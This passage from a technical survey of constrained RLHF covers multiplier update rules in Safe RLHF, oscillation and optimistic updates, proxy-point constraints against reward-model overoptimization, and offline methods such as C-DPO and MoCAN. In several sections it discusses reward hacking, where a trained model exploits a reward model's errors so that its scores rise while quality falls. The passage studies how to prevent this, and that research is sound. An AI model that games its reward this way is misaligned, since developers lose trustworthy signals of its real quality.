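| Learning rate for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the instruction-data loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |

They probably tightened the budget after the first round because zero is a weak limit. Alpaca's responses were split almost evenly around zero cost, and a model can have an average cost of zero with half of its responses unsafe. Comparing the rounds doesn't isolate the effect of the tighter budget, because the prompts, the scoring models and the weight on the instruction data changed too. The two budgets of −3 also applied to different cost models, so they weren't exactly the same limit.

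The update rule for λ is

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − b)

The Lagrangian depends on λ through the term λ · (average cost − b), whose derivative with respect to ln λ is the term itself. Each gradient step therefore adds α times that term to ln λ. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive, because each update multiplies λ by a positive number.

One update of λ changes the training signal very little. With the settings of round 2 and an average cost of −1, which is 2 above the budget, ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, so λ goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.04 ≈ 0.520. The training signal, leaving aside the KL penalty, is (r − λc)/(1 + λ). For a response with reward 2 and cost 1, it falls from 1.5/1.5 = 1.00 to 1.480/1.520 ≈ 0.97. For a safer response with reward 1 and cost −3, it rises from 1.67 to 1.68.

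If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would need 13 updates to double from 0.5 to 1 but about 63 to double from 0.1 to 0.2, because the extra factor of λ in the rule makes small multipliers change slowly. A multiplier that has shrunk while the model was safe is therefore slow to rise when costs increase again. Growth accelerates as the multiplier gets larger, so a large multiplier can rise too quickly.

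Dividing the training signal by 1 + λ keeps it from growing with λ, but when λ is 9, cost already has 90% of the weight and helpfulness only 10%. If no model could meet the budget, λ would keep rising until training did almost nothing except lower costs.

The moving average of the cost smooths out noise, but it also makes λ respond partly to the model as it was several updates earlier.

### Fixed weights against a moving multiplier

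To test whether the moving multiplier helps, Dai and colleagues also trained models on r − νc with a fixed weight ν. They tried seven values (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and used GPT-4 to compare each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

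This result is surprising because, in theory, a fixed weight can do just as well. With a KL penalty and a model that can represent any distribution, the constrained optimum is also the unique optimum for some fixed λ. Adjusting λ during training can save the developer from searching for that value, but it can't lead to a better optimum.

Using only seven weights may explain the gap. In the earlier three-response example, the right multiplier was 0.228. The nearest weights on this grid are 0.01, which gives an average cost of 0.79, and 0.5, which gives −1.07. The weight of 0.5 meets the budget of zero, but the reward after the KL penalty is 0.82, compared with 1.21 at the optimum.

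The problem gets worse as the KL penalty gets weaker. Li and colleagues use a toy problem with two responses. One has reward 1 and cost 0.7, the other has reward 0 and cost −0.3, and the budget is 0, so a model may give the costly response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. At λ = 1 both responses have the same combined score of 0.3, so the best model is the reference model itself. Other weights give very different results:

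| Fixed weight λ | Probability of the costly response | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

A 10% error in the weight is enough to ruin the balance. Safe RLHF's β was also small, at 0.1, so the range of useful weights could have been narrow if training had come close to the optimum.

But a coarse grid can explain only part of the result. In the ideal case, every fixed weight gives a model on the Pareto front. A moving multiplier could then balance the two goals better than any of the seven weights, but it couldn't produce a model that was better than any of theirs on both goals. If it did so in practice, real training must differ from the ideal case.

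One difference is that real training stops early. Dai and colleagues trained for three or four passes over the prompts, and with β at 0.1 the exact optimum is probably far from the starting point. The final model then depends on the path of training, which a moving λ changes by shifting effort to whichever goal is behind. The scale of the signal may also matter. Safe RLHF divides it by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't divide by 1 + ν. If those runs used the same β, the KL penalty at ν = 100 was tiny compared with the cost term, and weak regularization may have caused some of the damage at high weights.

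A real network also can't represent every distribution. Suppose that training can reach only three models, with average reward and cost of (2, 2), (0.8, 0) and (0, −2). If the budget is zero, the middle one is best. But no fixed λ selects it, because its r − λc is higher than the high-reward model's only when λ is above 0.6, and higher than the low-cost model's only when λ is below 0.4. This couldn't happen if the network could represent every distribution, since mixing the other two models half and half would give a reward of 1 at a cost of 0. A moving multiplier would swing around 0.5, where those two models tie, and the result would depend on when training stopped.

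Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, also found an advantage for learned weights. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards. For the fixed-weight version, they picked the best weights from 10 runs, the same number they used to find limits for the constrained versions. Two of their three versions with learned multipliers beat the fixed weights, and the third was unstable. When they trained for three times the original 128,000 steps, a constrained version also held up better than the fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run. However, they set the constrained versions' limits at the proxy points, beyond which higher scores stop meaning better text, so the changing weights can't account for all of the advantage.

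Their suggested explanation is that even the optimal multipliers, if they stay fixed, may not lead training to the solution. The toy problem shows how this can happen when there is no KL penalty. Let p be the probability of the costly response. Without the penalty, the objective at a fixed λ is

p − λ · (p − 0.3) = p · (1 − λ) + 0.3λ

At λ = 1 this equals 0.3 for every p, so a model that meets the budget exactly ties with one that always gives the costly response and has an average cost of 0.7. Below λ = 1 the best model always gives the costly response, and above it the best model never does, so no fixed weight makes p = 0.3 the only best choice. Fixing λ leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a best policy that makes no random choices. A constrained problem may need a random mixture, as Moskovitz and colleagues note. The KL penalty removes the tie by making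 one mixture strictly better than the others.

### Why the model and the multiplier can circle each other

Letting λ move doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose λ starts below 1 in the toy problem without a KL penalty. The model gives the costly response more and more often, and once p passes 0.3, the model exceeds the budget and λ starts to rise. But p keeps rising until λ reaches 1, and by then the model is far over budget. Then p falls, but λ continues to rise until p is back to 0.3. At that point λ is well above 1, so p keeps falling below 0.3, and the same overshoot happens in the other direction.

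Li and colleagues show with a simpler problem that such cycles can grow. Suppose we adjust x to increase the product xy and y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. Each step adds αy to x and subtracts αx from y, which moves the pair around the solution but also slightly away from it. With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step and doubles after about 139 steps.

The average of all the points along such a path can still converge to the solution, and Moskovitz and colleagues point out that for their method, too, only the averages are guaranteed to converge. This isn't much help in practice, because using the average would mean keeping every intermediate model and picking one at random for each response, whereas developers normally release the last model from training.

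The KL penalty damps the cycles by pulling the model towards a single best answer for each λ, but whether the damping is strong enough depends on the step sizes. Li and colleagues ran their toy problem with the KL penalty and a step size of 0.6 for both the model and λ, and the ordinary updates kept oscillating. With these settings, if both updates start from the same old values, each step near the solution increases the distance from it by about 2%. The oscillation would die out if λ's step size were below β divided by the variance of the cost, which is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24.

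Large language models are less predictable than this, but the same trade-off applies to them. A multiplier that updates quickly can overshoot, and one that updates slowly may still be far from the right value when training ends.

### Bounds, momentum and clipping

Moskovitz and colleagues describe several changes that made the multipliers more stable. They pass each raw multiplier μ through the sigmoid σ, which keeps the weight on the constraint between 0 and 1. With one constraint, the main objective gets the remaining weight, 1 − σ(μ). Safe RLHF uses the same weighting with μ = ln λ, because σ(ln λ) = λ/(1 + λ). For constraints that require a score to match a target exactly, they use tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, so that training can also lower a score that is too high.

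They also use very little momentum when updating the multipliers. Momentum adds a fraction of each update to the next, which speeds up steady progress but makes it harder to change direction. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, after a long period over budget, a multiplier would keep rising by the equivalent of 90 more updates once the violation ended. With their setting of 0.1, it rises by the equivalent of about an eighth of one update. They found that with more momentum, the multipliers could stay high for too long after the model had met a constraint and low for too long after it had broken one.

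Moskovitz and colleagues also measure violations differently, using the rewards the model actually received instead of predicted rewards. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually train a network to predict future reward, but its predictions are inaccurate early in training and can make a model appear to meet a limit it is breaking. Safe RLHF avoids the same error by averaging the cost model's actual scores.

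Smooth bounds flatten out at the ends, so the weight changes slowly there even when the raw multiplier falls. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the version with tanh as a baseline for their own method. They used large batches and so had few training steps, and they found that the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met the constraint. For example, if the raw multiplier has climbed to 3, tanh gives a weight of 0.995, and lowering the multiplier by 1 only reduces the weight to 0.964. They switched to clipping, which stops the multiplier at −1 and 1, so a decrease of 1 from the upper limit reduces the weight to 0.

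Even with clipping, response length varied more unpredictably under constrained training than under any other method they compared. They used constrained training as a baseline for a rival method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than their own. But the instability fits what Moskovitz and colleagues saw in one of their own versions.

Another option is to update λ several times for every update of the model. The algorithm in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does this, and keeps λ within a bounded range. With a cost constraint, the Lagrangian is linear in λ while the model stays fixed, so repeated updates push λ to the top of its range whenever the model is over budget and to zero whenever it is under. With enough updates, λ switches between these two values and acts much like a rectified penalty, which penalizes only cost above the limit. The paper's convergence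 proof for this algorithm assumes an objective that curves in λ, so it does not cover the Lagrangian of a cost constraint.

The opposite approach is to train the model almost to convergence for each value of λ. This reduces the interference between the two updates, but Li and colleagues point out that each change in λ then requires another long round of training. Some methods avoid the problem by solving for λ before training the model.

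### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues propose a different remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method. "Primal" refers to the model and "dual" to the multiplier. The ordinary method updates λ using the current violation of the budget. The optimistic method estimates what the violation will be after the next update and uses that instead. In their implementation, if g is the current gradient for ln λ and g′ is the previous one, the update uses

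2g − g′

This update adds the gradient's last change to its current value, as an estimate of the next gradient. If the gradient was 1.0 at the previous step and is 0.6 now, the update uses 0.2, so λ rises more slowly before the model reaches the budget. If the gradient then falls to 0.2, the update uses −0.2, and λ starts to fall while the model is still slightly over budget. An ordinary update would keep raising λ until the violation was gone, which causes the overshoot.

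When α = 0.1 in the problem with x and y, ordinary updates increase the distance from the solution by 0.5% per step. Optimistic updates still circle the solution, but they spiral inward, eventually reducing the distance by about 0.5% per step.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent any distribution, the last model and the last λ both converge to the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof requires that some model satisfies every constraint by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a real network with limited parameters and noisy gradients, they prove convergence only to a region around the best model the network can represent, and the size of that region depends on the approximation errors and the minimum probability. Any single response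 of several hundred words has an extremely small probability under a language model, so the guarantee may be very loose for real text.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts from the same project. They trained the model with ordinary PPO-style updates and applied the optimistic correction only to λ, so they tested a simplified version of the algorithm in the proofs.

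Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. With these settings, the optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the ordinary version became less safe by the end of training. The optimistic version also scored better on both reward and cost in evaluations of the finished models.

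This is good evidence that the correction makes training more tolerant of large steps. The evidence that it produces better models is weaker, because the results were evaluated with the same reward and cost models used in training, and a developer could avoid much of the instability by using smaller steps. However, the correction adds little overhead, since it only requires storing one extra number for each constraint.

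## Constraints that stop a model overoptimizing its reward models

The constraints described so far limit harm but not the reward, so training can still raise the reward to the point of overoptimization, where higher scores go with worse responses. The same kind of multiplier can guard against this by holding the reward at a chosen level.

### Where a reward stops being useful

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how response quality falls when a language model is trained too far against a reward model. Tracking quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those labels, keeping the rest for testing. They then trained a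 language model to raise a proxy's score and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

gold score = d · (A − B · log d)

where A and B are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(A/B − 1), where its height is B · d. If A = 1 and B = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.72 with a gold score of about 1.36, and by d ≈ 7.39 the whole gain is gone. A could stay the same for every size of proxy model, so a proxy's size affected only B, and larger proxies gave better gold scores. Lowering B to 0.4 in the example moves the peak out to d ≈ 4.48 and raises it to about 1.79. A developer therefore can't use one stopping point for all reward models.

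Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise. Responses that score 2 above average on the proxy will then score about 1 above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain comes from noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something else causes the fall.

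The usual defence is the KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping early. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The penalty is still common. *Unifying Stable Optimization* (2026) describes it as the way current methods combat reward hacking, or exploiting a reward model's errors. It adds that the penalty increasingly conflicts with PPO's clipping, because the penalty keeps the model near its starting point while clipping keeps it near its latest version.

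The KL penalty also applies to any movement away from the reference model, whichever reward causes it. When only one of several rewards has stopped being useful, the penalty restrains the model's progress on the others too.

### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues wanted each reward to rise only as far as its proxy point, the level at which it stops being a good guide to quality. In their experiments, GPT-2 continued transcripts of human conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The METEOR reward measures how closely the model's wording matches what the person said next, counting synonyms as well as exact words. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the generated line in the same category as the real one, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

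Their measure of real quality was also automatic. It averaged three metrics of overlap with the real line and three of text variety, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They chose these metrics so that optimizing either reward far enough would lower the average, and say they weren't trying to model human ratings. The experiment can therefore test whether a method copes with overoptimization, but it can't show when it would set in for human readers.

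To find the proxy point for each reward, they trained five runs on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty, and measured quality at intervals. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, and the peak marks the proxy point.

The peaks from separate runs are not necessarily the best pair of values, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose that two rewards u and v both start at 0, and quality is −(u − 2)² − (v − 2)², so the best point is u = v = 2. If training on u leaves v at 0, quality peaks at u = 2. But if v rises half as fast as u, quality keeps improving until u = 2.4, because the gain from raising v outweighs the loss from overshooting on u. Training on v alone likewise gives v = 2.4, so separate runs would set both thresholds too high. When the rewards conflict, separate runs would set the thresholds too low. For example, if v falls by half as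 much as u rises, quality peaks at u = 0.8. Goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness could produce this second error.

Moskovitz and colleagues handled the interaction by pooling the ten runs. Each measurement gave an intent score, a METEOR score and a quality score. They fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to these points and took its highest point as the joint proxy point, ignoring regions with little data. The thresholds in their experiments were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

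The exact location of that peak is uncertain. A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has at least 66 coefficients, and the 200 data points (20 from each of ten runs) lie along ten training paths instead of covering the whole area. No run reached the predicted best point. The peak stayed in the same region with only five measurements per run, so its rough location seems reliable.

### Caps, floors and exact targets

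Once the proxy points are known, there are several ways to use them. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four with ordinary PPO:

| Method | What training aims for | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | KL divergence at most 0.5 |
| PPO-SAT | Each reward close to its proxy point | None on the rewards; a penalty for missing |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Each reward at least its proxy point |
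| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point, and KL at most 0.5 |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

Ordinary PPO here already constrains the KL divergence by strengthening the penalty when the divergence exceeds 0.5 and weakening it when the divergence is lower. It does not limit the rewards.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO use the negative KL divergence from the reference model as the main reward. The model therefore changes as little as possible while reaching the required scores, rather than gaining as much reward as possible for a limited amount of change. Without the score thresholds, the best model would be the reference model itself.

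Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the thresholds. The Lagrangian for μ-PPO is

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + μ₁ · (E[r₁] − θ₁) + μ₂ · (E[r₂] − θ₂)

and the derivation used for ordinary RLHF gives its best model for fixed multipliers:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(μ₁r₁(x, y) + μ₂r₂(x, y)) / Z(x)

RLHF would produce this model from a weighted sum of the two rewards with β = 1. So, as with a cost budget, fixed weights could reach the same model in the ideal case.

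The floors in μ-PPO and the exact targets in ξ-PPO lead to different models when the rewards are correlated. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses, both rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The targets are 1 for the first reward and 0.5 for the second. In μ-PPO, setting μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 raises the first reward to 1 but also raises the second to 0.8, well past its proxy point of 0.5, because a floor does not lower a score that is too high. In ξ-PPO the multipliers can be negative, and values of 1.67 and −0.83 bring both rewards exactly to their targets. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.63, compared with 0.50 for μ-PPO.

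All-PPO's main objective raises the same rewards that its constraints limit, so each multiplier has to grow until it cancels its reward's fixed weight, and then shrink when the score drops.

PPO-SAT penalizes the squared distance between each reward and its proxy point instead of using multipliers, but a developer still has to choose the penalty weights. The published pseudocode also has a flaw that the paper doesn't discuss: it applies the penalty to each response's score, not the average. An individual intent score is either 0 or 1, so with a target of 0.48, a matching intent gets a penalty of 0.52² = 0.27 and a mismatch gets 0.48² = 0.23. If the actual code works this way, training slightly favors the wrong intent.

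### Results on GPT-2

Of the constrained versions, only μ-PPO and ξ-PPO beat fixed weights. Over five random seeds they also scored higher on the quality measure than All-PPO and PPO-SAT, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The rewards mostly behaved as each formulation intended. They reached or exceeded their thresholds under μ-PPO, stayed below them under All-PPO, and came close to them under ξ-PPO. The intent score under μ-PPO kept rising past its proxy point, as in the example with correlated rewards, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this is why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

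They then reran ξ-PPO, once with both thresholds 10% lower and once with both 10% higher. Lower thresholds gave faster progress at first, because the model reached them and began reducing its KL divergence sooner, but quality levelled off at a lower point. With higher thresholds, final quality was also worse, because training kept raising the rewards past the point where they were useful instead of reducing the KL divergence.

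The test of higher thresholds may have been harsher than a 10% increase suggests. A METEOR score of 0.23 was near the top of what the runs trained on METEOR alone reached, so 0.253 may have been unattainable, especially together with an intent score of 0.53. Raising the thresholds slightly, but within the reachable range, might do less damage. The separate proxy points gave worse results than the joint one, which is better evidence that the precise thresholds matter.

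ξ-PPO was also the version that held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. But that test had only three seeds, and one of the ξ-PPO runs became unstable after about twice the normal training time. Its METEOR score fell below the target and its quality dropped too.

Moskovitz and colleagues note that oscillation is worse when a threshold is near the middle of the reward's range, and that averaging over several runs can hide it. This is a problem for their method because it uses proxy points as thresholds, and these usually fall near the middle. In their example runs, All-PPO had the largest swings, and the METEOR multiplier in ξ-PPO also oscillated between long stable periods.

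The optimistic updates of Li and colleagues might damp these swings, but their convergence proof covers minimum scores, like those in μ-PPO, and not the exact targets of ξ-PPO. An exact target amounts to a minimum and a maximum at the same value, so no model can satisfy both with the margin the proof requires. Allowing each reward to vary within a narrow band around its proxy point would restore the margin but make the targets slightly less precise.

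### Searching for thresholds within one run

The original procedure takes ten runs to find the proxy points and another to use them, or about 1.4 million steps at 128,000 steps per run. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, using the Nelder-Mead method, which needs measurements of quality but no gradients.

With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It scores each pair by training the model towards those thresholds with ξ-PPO and then measuring the model's real quality. The search then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. For example, if the worst pair is (0.43, 0.19) and the midpoint is (0.45, 0.20), the next candidate is (0.47, 0.21). If that scores better than all the others, the search tries a point twice as far from the midpoint, at (0.49, 0.22). If it scores badly, the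 search tries a point between the midpoint and the worst pair, and if that fails too, it moves the candidates closer to the best one.

The search started close to the reference model's scores, because random starting points led to combinations that GPT-2 couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The team also limited each candidate to an eighth of the training steps, so that the model wouldn't spend most of the run training toward an unreachable target.

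The search did well using about a fifth of the computation, although it sometimes settled on a local peak instead of the best point. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting candidates had a fair chance of already including a good pair.

They repeated the test with a third reward, the text-overlap metric BLEU, and the search again beat PPO with fixed weights while using a third of the total training steps. But BLEU was already one of the six metrics in their quality measure. Unless they changed that measure, both methods were trained partly on the metrics used to evaluate them, which makes overoptimization less of a threat.

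### The need for a better judge

Every version of the method requires some way to measure real quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Finding the joint proxy point took about 200 measurements. If people had to rate 100 responses for each measurement, two rewards would require about 20,000 ratings before the final model started training. More rewards would make the surface harder to fit.

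A developer who can measure quality often enough could stop training when it peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that early stopping works poorly for combined rewards, because each reward stops being useful at a different time. Their argument is good when there are several rewards but weak when there is only one.

Developers may be able to reuse thresholds to some extent across language models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained with the same proxy reward model. The gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. So a proxy point may depend more on the reward model than on the size of the language model. Developers would still have to take new measurements for a newly trained reward model.

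The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. GPT-2 was four years old when the paper appeared, and each ordinary run took 8 to 10 hours on one graphics processor. The paper's sample outputs also raise doubts about the quality measure. In one conversation, a speaker is upset that New York University has rejected them. The ξ-PPO model replies "What did you do?", which scores 0.65. The PPO-SAT model asks whether something happened to them, which most people would find kinder, but this reply scores only 0.62.

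### A re-test with learned reward models

In their 2025 paper on behavior-supported regularization, Dai and colleagues tested constrained PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. They used Alpaca-7B as the language model and trained a Llama3-8B gold model on 57,000 preference pairs. They then used the gold model to relabel 30,000 pairs, on which they trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters.

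They chose ξ-PPO, the best of the earlier methods, with a single reward. To find the proxy point, they ran PPO without a KL penalty several times, noted where the gold score began to fall, and took the most conservative of those points as the threshold.

The constraint kept the proxy reward close to its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. The researchers conclude that the proxy score alone may not show where overoptimization begins. Many models can have the same average proxy score, even though some write much better responses than others.

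In theory, minimizing the KL divergence should determine which of those models training produces, because the best solution for one reward and one threshold is unique. The drifting gold reward therefore suggests that training hadn't reached that solution, which is consistent with the unstable multipliers and erratic response lengths in the same experiments. More stable multipliers might have helped.

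But the test used only one reward, so it was unlikely to show an advantage for ξ-PPO. With one reward, the method's ideal solution is the model that RLHF gives with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/ξ, where ξ is the multiplier, so a developer could in principle get the same result by tuning β. The advantages that Moskovitz and colleagues describe come from balancing several rewards, which Dai and colleagues didn't test.

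They attribute overoptimization to the language model starting to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. To test this, they added a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in that data. A response counts as unsupported if it contains any token to which this output assigns almost no probability. In one run, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.10% of those between unsupported ones, and two repeat runs gave similar gaps. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training.

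Their alternative method assigns a very low value during training whenever the model chooses an unsupported token, and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. It achieved the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes and avoided overoptimization at KL distances where a KL penalty no longer did. Another approach is to combine several reward models. In the experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024), this prevented overoptimization when used with a small KL penalty.

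Dai and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold model. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response 82.94% of the time. The model trained with ordinary PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158 steps. Over the same period, the win rate for their own method rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. Even a fairly accurate reward model can therefore make a model worse within 160 steps if nothing restrains training. They didn't include constrained PPO in this test, so the results don't show whether a proxy-point constraint would have prevented the decline.

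## Constrained training without online reinforcement learning

Several groups have tried to meet Safe RLHF's limit on average cost using only stored preference data, instead of scoring new responses throughout training. This takes little more computation than DPO. It is possible because the best model for any given λ has a known formula, which a developer can use to estimate the model's average cost and choose λ before training.

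### The dual function

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian reaches its highest value at the model π_λ, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales. That highest value, seen as a function of λ, is the dual function:

g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λb

Here Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's responses to x. The first term comes from the same rearrangement that gave the closed form, and λb is the part of the Lagrangian that doesn't depend on the model.

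For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as high as the objective of any model that meets the budget, because such a model has E[c] ≤ b, so the term −λ(E[c] − b) is never negative. If some model has an average cost strictly below b, the minimum of g equals the best objective within the budget, and the right multiplier is the λ that minimizes g.

Differentiating g gives its slope and its curvature:

dg/dλ = b − (average cost of π_λ)

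d²g/dλ² = (variance of c among π_λ's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts) / β

So g decreases as λ increases, as long as π_λ violates the constraint. Variance is never negative, so g is convex, and simple descent can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

In the example with three responses to one prompt, g is 1.309 at λ = 0, 1.212 at λ = 0.228 and 1.359 at λ = 0.5. Newton's method finds the minimum by dividing the slope by the curvature to choose each step. At λ = 0 the slope is −0.816 and the curvature is 3.05, so the first step goes to λ = 0.267. The second goes to 0.228, the correct multiplier to three decimal places.

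That search needs only the reference model's probabilities and the three pairs of scores. For a real language model, one can sample a set of responses from the reference model once and store each response's reward r and cost c. To estimate the average cost at any λ, one weights each stored response by exp((r − λc)/β), rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the costs. Trying another λ takes a moment on an ordinary computer, whereas Safe RLHF has to adjust λ while it trains the language model.

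### Alternating between λ and DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces C-DPO (constrained DPO), an early method that uses the slope of the dual function but still trains a model for each λ. C-DPO starts from some λ, runs DPO to get the best model for it, compares that model's average cost with the budget, and adjusts λ.

DPO needs preference pairs that reflect the combined score r − λc, but annotators compared the stored responses for helpfulness and harm separately. Liu and colleagues therefore relabel the pairs with a pretrained reward model and cost model. Suppose one response has reward 3 and cost 2, and the other has reward 2 and cost −1. At λ = 0.2 their combined scores are 2.6 and 2.2, so the first response is more likely to be preferred. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 2.0 and 2.5, so the second is more likely to be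 preferred.

They prove that DPO on enough relabelled pairs has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on r − λc. They do not prove that a limited number of updates to λ ends near the right multiplier. They tested models built on Llama-2-7B with a budget of zero. The scores below are averages over five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, and the number after the ± sign is the spread of individual responses.

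| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 meets the cost limit and has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1, but Beaver-v1 is much safer, at more than 11 points below the limit. Given the spread of the costs, about 49% of the responses from C-DPO with λ = 0.4 would be on the unsafe side of zero if the costs followed a normal distribution, against about 13% for Beaver-v1. The result shows that C-DPO can get closer to the limit, which doesn't make it a safer or better model.

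C-DPO also needs a full DPO run each time λ changes. The dual function makes those extra runs unnecessary, at least in the ideal case.

### Solving for λ once

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the dual function first and then trains the language model once. The method has two versions, MoCAN for developers who have a reward model and a cost model, and PeCAN for developers who have only preference pairs.

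To test MoCAN, the researchers drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model, a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. They scored the responses with the reward model r and cost model c from the first round of Safe RLHF, then found λ by minimizing the dual function g on those scores. Finally, they relabeled about 27,000 stored pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF data using r − λc and ran DPO on them.

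They set the budget relative to the reference model, requiring the trained model's average cost to be lower than the reference model's by a chosen margin. This amounts to setting b to the reference model's average cost minus the margin. Adding a constant to every cost for a given prompt changes both averages equally, so the limit doesn't depend on the cost model's zero point, and they can use a cost model trained on comparisons alone. But a developer has to know how harmful the reference model is, since a large improvement on a very harmful model may still leave the trained model harmful.

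To check the predictions, they trained a model at each of eight values of λ and measured how much lower its average cost was than the reference model's. A negative number means the cost was higher.

| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
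| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. This is good evidence that one can choose λ before training. But the predictions and measurements both come from the same cost model, so the table doesn't show whether people would find the models safer.

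MoCAN was the safest method in the study at each level of helpfulness when GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with the reference model's. The Safe RLHF model in that comparison was Beaver-v1, from the first of three rounds. Huang and colleagues trained each model in about 15 hours on one graphics card. They estimated 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF by extrapolating from a different method's running time.

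Small errors in the scoring models provably cause only small violations of the constraint. The possible violation grows as the trained model moves away from the reference model, because the scoring models may be less accurate on responses that the reference model rarely gives.

PeCAN replaces the scoring models with two extra DPO runs, one on the helpfulness pairs and one on the safety pairs. Let π_r and π_s be the resulting models. As in DPO, log-probability ratios stand in for the scores, so the combined score is

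β · log(π_r/π₀) + λ · β · log(π_s/π₀)

PeCAN uses this score to find λ, then relabels the pairs and trains a third model. It did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

Solving for λ only once assumes that the network can represent the distribution in the formula. If it can't, even the best λ may not lead to the best model the network can reach.

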